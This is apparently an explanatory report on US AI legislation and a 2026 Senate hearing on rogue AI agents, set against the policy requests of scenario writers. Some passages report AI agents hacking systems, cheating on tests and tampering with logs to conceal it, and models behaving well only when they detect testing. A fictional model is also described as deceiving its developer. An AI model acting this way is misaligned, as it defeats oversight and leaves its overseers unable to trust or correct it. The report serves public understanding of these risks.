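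To explain the danger, he said that people at an AI company are now like managers of AI employees, but after automation would be more like the board of a company where everyone else is an AI. They would depend on explanations written by AI as events moved faster and faster. The attack on Hugging Face involved a group of about a thousand agents, and he expected automated companies to run groups hundreds of times larger. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations.

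Kokotajlo also warned that companies could easily mistake a temporary patch for a solution. He thought the science of alignment was closer to psychology than to engineering, and he noted that the agents in the July attack had apparently received some alignment training and had reasonable scores on alignment tests.

### Why misalignment may become harder to detect

Kokotajlo gave the senators three reasons to expect worse, one of which was that models can increasingly detect when people are testing or watching them. Such a model could behave well only during tests, so he predicted that test results would soon provide "almost no evidence" about what it would do in a new situation. He called these models "situationally aware", a technical term unrelated to Aschenbrenner's title. Clark had told Dunn something similar about sleeper agents, but developers plant those deliberately, whereas the models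 Kokotajlo described learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Kokotajlo also expected companies to lose their best way to see what a model is thinking. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and researchers can check it for signs of deception. He said this "golden era" was ending. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Researchers had already studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Hobbhahn said they could train other models to translate, but that would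 be "a very brittle solution". In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain survives by returning to models that reason in readable English.

The last reason was that AI is becoming superhuman at hacking, and a misaligned model could use this skill to hide what it had done. Chris Painter, METR's president, described agents in the July incident that had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to conceal it, partly by interfering with logs. Investigators found out anyway, but Kokotajlo fears much more capable systems in a year or two, and we can't infer from a failed attempt in 2026 whether those systems would also be caught.

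### The two requests

Kokotajlo first asked for far more transparency about the AI industry. He said several groups of agents had gone rogue and at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems. But OpenAI, he said, had let METR investigate only one incident and had given it six days on the premises. He compared this to inviting an inspector to Jurassic Park after a worker's death and then forbidding questions about the other escaped dinosaurs.

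His example is also relevant to the independent auditors promised the day before in the White House Accord, who can't check much if the company decides which incidents to show them and for how long. And it weakens the reassurance Clark gave Dunn in 2025, because when publication is voluntary, the public learns only what a company chooses to study and release.

His other request was to move computing power away from AI research. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for this research, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. The rest could go to customers, safety research and lower prices. This is stricter than the 20% he had given as an example in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox.

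If research were limited to 10% of computing power, a company with 100 units that uses 50 for research would have to cut this to 10. If its total then grew by half an order of magnitude a year, the rate that Aschenbrenner assumes for leading models, it would have 500 units after about 17 months and could again use 50 for research. On these assumptions, a fixed share sets research computing back by nearly a year and a half but doesn't stop its growth. The delay to automation could be longer or shorter, since research also depends on people and ideas.

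Enforcement would also be difficult, because a company could call an experiment safety research, or count the training of a new model as a service to its customers. Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Amodei had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Kokotajlo proposed judging the outcome by whether progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic visibly slowed down, as he said it should if the three men meant it. Outsiders can see a slowdown only if the companies publish the figures, so his second request depends on his first.

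### How the senators responded

Others joined Kokotajlo in calling for transparency. Painter urged companies and the government to tell the public more about what leading models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. He said companies already rely on AI to monitor AI because agents do too much, too fast, for people to follow in detail. Several senators backed his call for public reporting of incidents, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Hobbhahn wanted independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public, and Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about the options for a law on incident reporting.

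By contrast, the reports by Liu, Krishnan and Roll Call mention no senator who took up the cut in research computing. Several senators argued against any slowdown. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, saw policymakers as stuck "between a rock and a hard place", because the United States could fall behind if China didn't accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, was sure that China would not pause if America did. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

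Gallego thought this underestimated Beijing's fear of losing control. He asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents run loose in its economy. It is a good question, but it supports a narrower conclusion than a pause, because China might tightly control its agents at home and still push its researchers to catch up. Kokotajlo's own answer is that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, but none of the three reports mentions him repeating it to the senators.

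Kokotajlo's forecast wasn't unusual on this panel. Hobbhahn thought the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Liu calls this only a possibility and gives no odds, so the two estimates differ somewhat, but they describe roughly the same period. The agreement means less than it would in a survey, because the organisers of a hearing choose the witnesses.

Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, said AI was mainly making known attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, rather than inventing new ones. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had guided an attacker towards a water utility's control network and tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly, so Gaudette asked for better information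 sharing and a clear federal contact during an attack, neither of which requires Congress to accept any claim in *AI 2027*.

### The argument about liability

Hawley's main interest was making AI companies pay for harm. He treated an AI agent as a product like any other, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." The day before, he had announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported. The bill would also confirm that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

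Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought the courts could already do a lot. Victims might sue under state law for negligence or over a defective product, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. An advocacy group had just sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". But Ohm expected years of confusing case law if Congress left the matter to judges.

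He said criminal law fits worse because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard legislators wrote for people. An agent may break into a computer even though nobody at the company intended it to. He therefore urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

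Strict liability goes further than Hawley's announced bill, though his slogan suggests otherwise. If an agent shut down a hospital's emergency room despite the developer's careful testing, the developer would pay under strict liability. Under a recklessness standard, the hospital would have to prove that the developer had ignored a serious risk, and it might well lose. Krishnan describes Hawley as "pushing for strict developer liability", which fits Hawley's remarks about faulty products better than it fits his bill.

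Democrats on the panel put more weight on mandatory standards and reviews. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut mocked the White House's "morally binding" pledge, saying that companies could stop being morally bound. He asked for support for an earlier Hawley bill he had co-sponsored, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. In June 2025, Beall had asked the House committee for a similar testing programme. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

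Kokotajlo apparently thinks liability is necessary but not enough. A viewer who commented under his published statement understood him to say that companies have too much to gain from reaching AGI first, and that penalties may come long after the harm. The objection is especially strong for the disaster he fears most, since nobody could sue after the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. Liability was not one of Kokotajlo's two requests to the senators, and it isn't on the earlier list of twelve from Aschenbrenner, Marsh and the Plan A team. Hawley announced his bill the day before the hearing, so the bill can't have come from what Kokotajlo said there.

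## Which recommendations were written into federal bills?

Members of Congress have been more willing than the White House to impose requirements on AI companies. Since May 2025 they have introduced or announced bills that would track chips, protect whistleblowers, license auditors and ban superintelligence. The table compares eight of these bills with the twelve requests that Aschenbrenner, Marsh and the Plan A team made. R, D and I stand for Republican, Democrat and independent.

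| Bill | Lead sponsors | Date | Main duty | Request matched | Evidence | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Cotton (R) | May 2025 | Build location checks into exported AI chips | 6 (chip registry), in part | Resemblance only | Introduced May 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley (R) | May 2025 | Do not punish staff who report dangers | 10 (whistleblowers) | Resemblance only | Not law in November 2026 |
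| AGI Safety Act | Krishnamoorthi (D) | June 2025 | Align AGI with human values | None | None | Promised June 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 29 September 2025 | Submit models to federal testing | 9 (disclosure), to officials only | Resemblance only | In Senate committee, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | 23 July 2026 | Publish safety rules and accept audits | 1 (secure labs) and 9, in part | Resemblance only | In House committee, September 2026 |
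| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | 23 July 2026 | Keep a way to shut systems down | None | None | Not law in November 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | September 2026 | None; voluntary guidelines on agents | None | None | Announced September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | 23 September 2026 | Stop building superintelligence | 11 (research cap) and 12 (delay), in part | Resemblance only | In committee, November 2026 |

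Legislators rarely cite what they have read, but Bernie Sanders did in his *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a March 2026 bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. He quoted a 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He also quoted a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Six months after the moratorium bill, Sanders introduced another bill with both a pause and a prohibition. The letter and the call are likelier sources for it than either scenario.

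### Five narrower bills

The Chip Security Act is the bill closest to Marsh's chip registry. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wants it to keep smugglers from getting advanced American chips into China. Exported chips would need a built-in way of checking their location, and exporters would have to report any that turned up in the wrong place. These checks alone could not verify the deal that Marsh has in mind, because they would give China no information about the chips in American data centres. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) records another bipartisan bill on exports, which went to the Senate Banking Committee on 30 April 2026. That bill has no row in the table because the AI Futures team is split on export controls.

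The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is the bill that most closely matches a single recommendation. Introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, it would forbid AI companies to retaliate against workers who report dangers or violations of the law to officials, to Congress or to their own managers. Grassley has written whistleblower laws for decades, so he had little need for Kokotajlo's suggestion. The bill would do little to protect the whistleblower in *AI 2027*, who leaks the safety team's memo to a newspaper.

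At the House hearing of June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi promised to introduce the AGI Safety Act. It would require AGI to be aligned with human values, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. WLRN's September 2026 survey of pending bills, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, doesn't list the Act. This is weak evidence that he never introduced it, since the survey also leaves out Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

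Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, who had asked at the same hearing about AI systems that do their own research. WLRN reports that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to suspend their systems or shut them down, which could include cutting off users. None of the scenario authors asked for this, perhaps because having a switch is easier than deciding to use it. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee is able to stop using Agent-4 but chooses to carry on.

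Under the milder Stop Rogue AI Act, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines on how organisations should track their AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The guidelines would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams, which says the sponsors introduced the bill on 3 September 2026. WLRN reported that they announced it on 9 September, and had found no formal introduction by the middle of the month.

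### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers AI systems that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The Energy Department would have to start a programme of classified tests on these systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer who refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

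The testers would look for loss of control, "scheming" (a system deceiving the people who run it) and use by foreign adversaries, among other dangers. The senators define loss of control broadly enough to include a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A chatbot that answered in English after a user asked for French would technically count, so officials would have to decide for themselves which failures matter.

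A more serious gap is that the bill does not require a system to pass the tests. A company may release a system as long as it takes part in the programme and gives the department what it asks for. A developer could receive alarming results and put the model on sale the same day without breaking this law. Hawley and Blumenthal apparently meant the tests to inform a later law, because the bill would give the department 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing requirements. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

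That plan is the part of the bill closest to the scenarios. The department would have to report on whether AI systems can automate AI development. It would also have to propose, but not carry out, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Unlike Marsh's registry, the monitoring would show how much work the chips are doing, which is closer to what a verified slowdown would need.

The department would also draw up options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Aschenbrenner expects the state to take over so that the United States can build superintelligence first, whereas the senators list nationalisation as one way to prevent or manage it. They also set a lower threshold for superintelligence than usual, covering systems that many researchers would call AGI. A system would qualify if it matched people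 across most tasks, worked by itself for long stretches and might be able to change its own functions to escape control.

The senators' bill would let officials demand the weights, which Kokotajlo would keep secret, but it would publish nothing, which is less public disclosure than he wants. Handing over the weights would also create another copy for spies to steal, and the bill has no rules on how the Energy Department should protect it.

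If this bill had been law in *AI 2027*, officials could have demanded information about Agent-4 as soon as OpenBrain began training it. But they could not have stopped OpenBrain from using Agent-4 internally, because the bill restricts only what leaves the developer's custody.

The bill's text names neither scenario nor any of their authors. Hawley invited Kokotajlo to testify a year after introducing the bill. A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support it at the end of September 2026.

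### The FRONTIER Act's auditors

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft was 269 pages long, with separate titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The following month, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, for which BillTrack50 lists three sponsors from each party.

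In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, credited the improvements to "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates." These could have included members of the AI Futures Project, but Peters doesn't name anyone there.

U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and sorts developers by size, with each level adding to the duties of the one below:

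- **Frontier developers**, of any size, must publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. These are companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.
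- **Very large frontier developers** must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization". The line is more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the licensed organisation judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough. The licensed organisation would have access to unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and could recommend changes. The company would have 14 days to respond, and the auditors another seven to give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

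This is far stronger than the White House Accord, under which the companies pick their own auditors and nobody licenses them. Here, the very large developers would still choose and presumably pay their verifiers, but the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence or approved a model that turned out to be unsafe.

The bill's safety standard is less reassuring, because the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with no upper limit on that risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If a company expected its model to cure most cancers, an auditor could correctly apply the test and still accept a substantial chance of disaster. Kokotajlo would probably want a stricter rule for companies that are racing.

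The bill would partly meet two of the scenario authors' requests. Safety frameworks would have to cover the protection of model weights, and companies would have to report any theft. This would put the labs under the legal duty Aschenbrenner wanted, which neither president imposed, though the Commerce Department would still have to decide how strong the defences must be. The public would see the frameworks and the audit reports, but companies could black out trade secrets and security details. Kokotajlo also wanted companies to describe what happens in their research clusters, which would reveal an intelligence explosion, but the bill would not require this.

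### A power to suspend development

The Commerce Secretary would be able to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has four stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close, the order comes first.
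2. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. With a full written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it for 90 days at a time on fresh findings.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but must obey it in the meantime unless the court says otherwise.

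A company that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who broke the order wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

None of the twelve requests is for a power like this, and it would address the crisis in *AI 2027* better than anything the White House has done. A model's deception of its developer to get around its controls would count as a critical safety incident if it indicated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers would also have to report dangers from internal use. OpenBrain's evidence against Agent-4 might therefore reach the Commerce Department without a leak, and the Secretary could order the company to stop using the model.

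A cautious Secretary might hesitate, however, because the evidence in the story is only circumstantial and sabotaged alignment research does not obviously threaten 50 lives in the near future. By then OpenBrain is also moving so fast that under a 45-day provisional order it would lose more than six years of research at the old pace and most of its lead over DeepCent. The Secretary would be under the same pressure as the fictional committee, and the bill has no way to get China to stop as well.

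The suspension power would also limit the government, because officials, including the President, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. The procedure would supply the standards and the right of appeal that five senators found missing when the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026. But the department had cited an undisclosed security concern. Officials who did the same could argue that they were acting on other grounds, and the courts would have to decide whether that was true.

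The critique *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* identifies two weaknesses in how the act would be implemented. First, officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner assumes, a developer in 2028 could match today's 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations, and the act's requirements wouldn't apply to the new model. Second, the act barely creates the office that would carry it out. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and would then license the auditors, but the sponsors' summary doesn't mention a budget or staff for the job.

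Obernolte and Trahan's bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier developers, a trade that matters a lot to states with such laws. The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

A bill from Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, and its definition of superintelligence changed between those dates.

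*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That definition would have banned AGI, and a hostile prosecutor might have applied it to models already on the market. The 23 September announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". This is much closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, though AI slightly better than an average person at most things would still qualify.

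Both versions have a second test, which covers any AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system could meet this test without being better than people at most tasks. The test is also difficult to apply, because directly checking whether an AI could overthrow the government would be unsafe.

The sponsors therefore also target warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar said the bill would immediately halt AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. This would go further than Kokotajlo's cap on computing power for research, which would still let AI do all the research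 the cap allowed.

Companies would also have to pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules and begun reviewing models. According to Landes (2026) in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the other two bills, and outside estimates suggest GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ in 2023. Any company trying to build a better model than the leading ones would almost certainly have to stop. Once the department was running, developers would have to submit plans before starting work on an advanced system and get approval before releasing it.

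Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would have to dissolve and give up its charter, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. These penalties might deter an executive who would treat a fine as a business expense, but nobody can punish a company after a superintelligence has taken control, so the bill's success depends almost entirely on the department noticing in time.

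Plan A would only delay superintelligence, whereas Sanders and Casar would ban it permanently, so a later Congress would have to repeal the law if researchers ever solved alignment. But Plan A is much more demanding, because it depends on China also delaying superintelligence and letting American auditors check. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, and would leave the details of verification to diplomats.

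Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere object to a compulsory pause without an international agreement, as Vance did. Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear weapons (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times). The comparison supports a treaty more than it supports pausing first, since Reagan did not disarm before the talks. Kokotajlo's argument that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress would help Sanders's case more, if it is right. On the day the bill was introduced, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". Marsh also had inspections in mind, and they would give a pause some chance of lasting.

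Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the ban, but sympathetic campaigners were divided. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The week before, Sanders had hosted a briefing for colleagues with experts whom the Associated Press did not name. If Kokotajlo or one of his co-authors was there, the grade in the table should rise to documented contact. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, Sanders pointed to frightening new stories about companies losing control of their technology. MeriTalk adds that his office cited the companies' promises to pause if their models outpaced their safeguards.

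### A select committee on AI

In the first weeks after the November 2026 elections, the Center for American Progress, a prominent think tank close to the Democratic Party, backed Marsh's most distinctive request, a joint select committee on AI, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026). The full title gives the purpose as action on "the danger of automated AI R&D", which the think tank considers urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

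Marsh had argued that AGI spans the jurisdictions of several existing committees, and the handling of bills since then supports this. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to Senate Commerce, the OVERWATCH Act went to Senate Banking, and the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees at once. The members who have questioned witnesses about superintelligence sit on other committees, which deal with China, government oversight and homeland security.

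The think tank's proposal matches the scenarios more closely than most of the bills do, since it combines an unusual institution with the specific danger that drives the plot of *AI 2027*. If it had appeared in May 2025, it would have been fairly good evidence that somebody there had read the AI Futures Project's work. But by November 2026, the leading companies were openly discussing automated AI research and Kokotajlo had described it to the Senate, so the author could have heard about the danger almost anywhere. Congress also has a long history of using joint committees for subjects that no existing committee is responsible for. Here too, the only evidence of a link is the resemblance, and the proposal comes from outside government.

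House Democrats already have their own commission, which opposed Obernolte and Trahan's draft. It can develop policy, but it is a poor substitute for what Marsh wants because it can't compel a chief executive to testify and has no Republican members who might later help pass a bill. Joint select committees usually investigate and recommend, so even with one, the standing committees would probably still have to approve any legislation.

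### What became law, and what the midterms changed

No bill in the table had become law by the date given for it, but Congress did pass one small measure on AGI, for the armed forces. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon in July 2025. The annual defence act that Trump signed that December provided for a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, to study how AGI might develop and what the military should do about it. No known record connects the committee to Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, despite the similar name, and "futures" is a common term in military planning. The committee slightly advances Marsh's aim of more AI expertise in government but places no duty on any AI company.

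The many bills introduced in September 2026 came too late for the session. Ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the House had only one working week left before the elections. In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune was revising a 2023 bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Drafts reportedly made AI companies legally responsible for mitigating harm from their models.

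Democrats then won both chambers. Wiblin counts at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats for them in *The Congress that could decide AI*, an episode of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* from shortly after the vote. Every bill in the table that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the old Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then chair the committees and decide which bills get a vote. Some of them want the strongest measures. Landes reports that after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause, a federal regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

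The numbers are less favourable than they look. If every Democrat supports a bill and all members vote, it still needs:

- 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, so 60 − 56 = 4 Republicans
- 67 votes in the Senate to override a veto, so 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans
- 290 votes in the House to override a veto, so 290 − 250 = 40 Republicans, or fewer if Democrats hold more than 250 seats

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win its first four Republican supporters. Hawley has already sponsored one, and Wiblin also mentions John Kennedy of Louisiana. The main obstacle is Trump, who rejects binding rules and can veto them. Although Wiblin wants a slowdown, he expects that a bill strong enough to slow the companies down would fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and that a weaker bill that could reach that threshold might not be worth much.

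Wiblin sees better prospects for popular, limited measures. Some might pass with veto-proof majorities, such as a law requiring companies to stop China from stealing their model weights before they train more powerful models. Such a law would make Aschenbrenner's first request compulsory and would be stricter than anything in the FRONTIER Act. Wiblin is less sure about whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and kill switches, but thinks they may have enough support too. The measures he expects to pass soon do not include a research cap, an agreed delay or a ban on superintelligence.

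Congress can also attach AI provisions to bills that the President can hardly refuse, such as the annual bill that funds the military. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to fund a larger CAISI, the government's AI testing office. The provision for the Pentagon's steering committee became law in much the same way, which shows that this approach works, at least for provisions the White House doesn't object to.

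Congress can investigate without the President's approval. Wiblin wants committees to ask company staff under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests. The answers would give the public part of the transparency that Kokotajlo asked the senators for. The House and Senate could also create a joint select committee by concurrent resolution, which the President doesn't have to sign, though a filibuster could hold it up in the Senate. If that happened, the new House majority could set up its own select committee in January without any Republican votes.

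## What happened in US states and in other countries?

California enacted the first binding American rules on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, the day Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. It took effect on 1 January 2026, but the senators' bill was still in committee that June.

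Other countries have much less power than the United States over the leading AI companies, most of which are American. But *AI 2027* had readers there too, and a member of the British House of Lords cited it when he questioned a minister.

### What California requires

SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold as in the Hawley and FRONTIER bills. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main requirements for developers:

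- publish a safety framework on their website
- post a report before making a new frontier model available to others
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents

California's law requires a company's safety framework to cover how it protects unreleased model weights, which partly meets Aschenbrenner's request for secure labs. Neither president had imposed such a duty. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law.

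California's SB 53 requires large developers to give the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the bill text from the California Legislature. This provision would apply to OpenBrain's use of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. If OpenBrain had been subject to the law and had properly assessed Agent-4, state officials would have learned of the danger without a leak, but SB 53 would not have given them the power to make the company stop.

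The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. This is in some tension with the legislature's reasons for passing the law. In the findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025), legislators noted that companies study the effects of their technology internally, and that public trust would benefit if people knew more about what frontier AI can do. Kokotajlo makes much the same argument, but he wants companies to publish what happens inside their research clusters. About half of what he asked for is in SB 53, which requires public safety plans and private reports on internal dangers.

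The law also protects whistleblowers, which meets Kokotajlo's tenth request before any federal law does. It mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, when they report to the authorities or to people with responsibility inside the company. It would cover a member of OpenBrain's safety team, but probably wouldn't protect them for sending the team's memo to the *New York Times*.

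An earlier version of SB 53, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have required developers to get a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own safety plans. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give a very young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. A company that ignores its published plan is breaking the law, but the Attorney General may have trouble finding out and will probably depend on whistleblowers.

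New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also makes large developers publish safety plans, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### An older bill

It is hard to credit either scenario for SB 53. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, four months before Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness". That bill would already have required the developers of the largest models to write safety plans, answer for them, and protect model weights from theft. Aschenbrenner later argued for better security at greater length and to a much bigger audience.

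The legislature passed SB 1047 that summer, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In August, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both former OpenAI researchers, had publicly criticised the company for opposing the bill. This links an *AI 2027* author to state legislation, but the bill was almost finished by then, and the scenario did not exist until eight months later. Kokotajlo was speaking as a former employee who had seen the company from the inside.

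After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which the Assembly committee credited with the idea of outside audits. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the source of SB 53. None of them wrote either scenario. People in these organisations may well have read *AI 2027*, which came out five months before the legislature passed the law, but they were reviving a bill that was older than the scenario. Unless a witness or a committee analyst cited one of the two scenarios, the match is resemblance only, and the evidence even for that is weak.

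States could not have done much more to meet the scenario authors' twelve requests, because most of them concern chips, federal agencies or China. A state can protect whistleblowers and demand safety plans, but it can't negotiate with Beijing or find out how many chips are in a data centre abroad.

### The attempt to stop the states

Congress nearly prevented SB 53 from having much effect. In May 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote, and the bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

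The Senate was using budget reconciliation, which allows only provisions that affect the budget, so the ban's supporters tied it to federal broadband funding. States could still regulate AI, but those that did would lose funds. Transformer reported in late June that the parliamentarian, the official who advises the Senate on its rules, had accepted the provision and then reopened discussions. She apparently wanted the text to make clear that a state risked only its share of $500 million in new funding, not its share of the whole $42.5 billion programme. Senator Ted Cruz said he had meant only the new money.

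The smaller sum was about 1.2% of the larger one (500 ÷ 42,500). A poor rural state might have given up regulation to keep its share of the larger sum. With only the smaller sum at stake, California and New York could have chosen to regulate.

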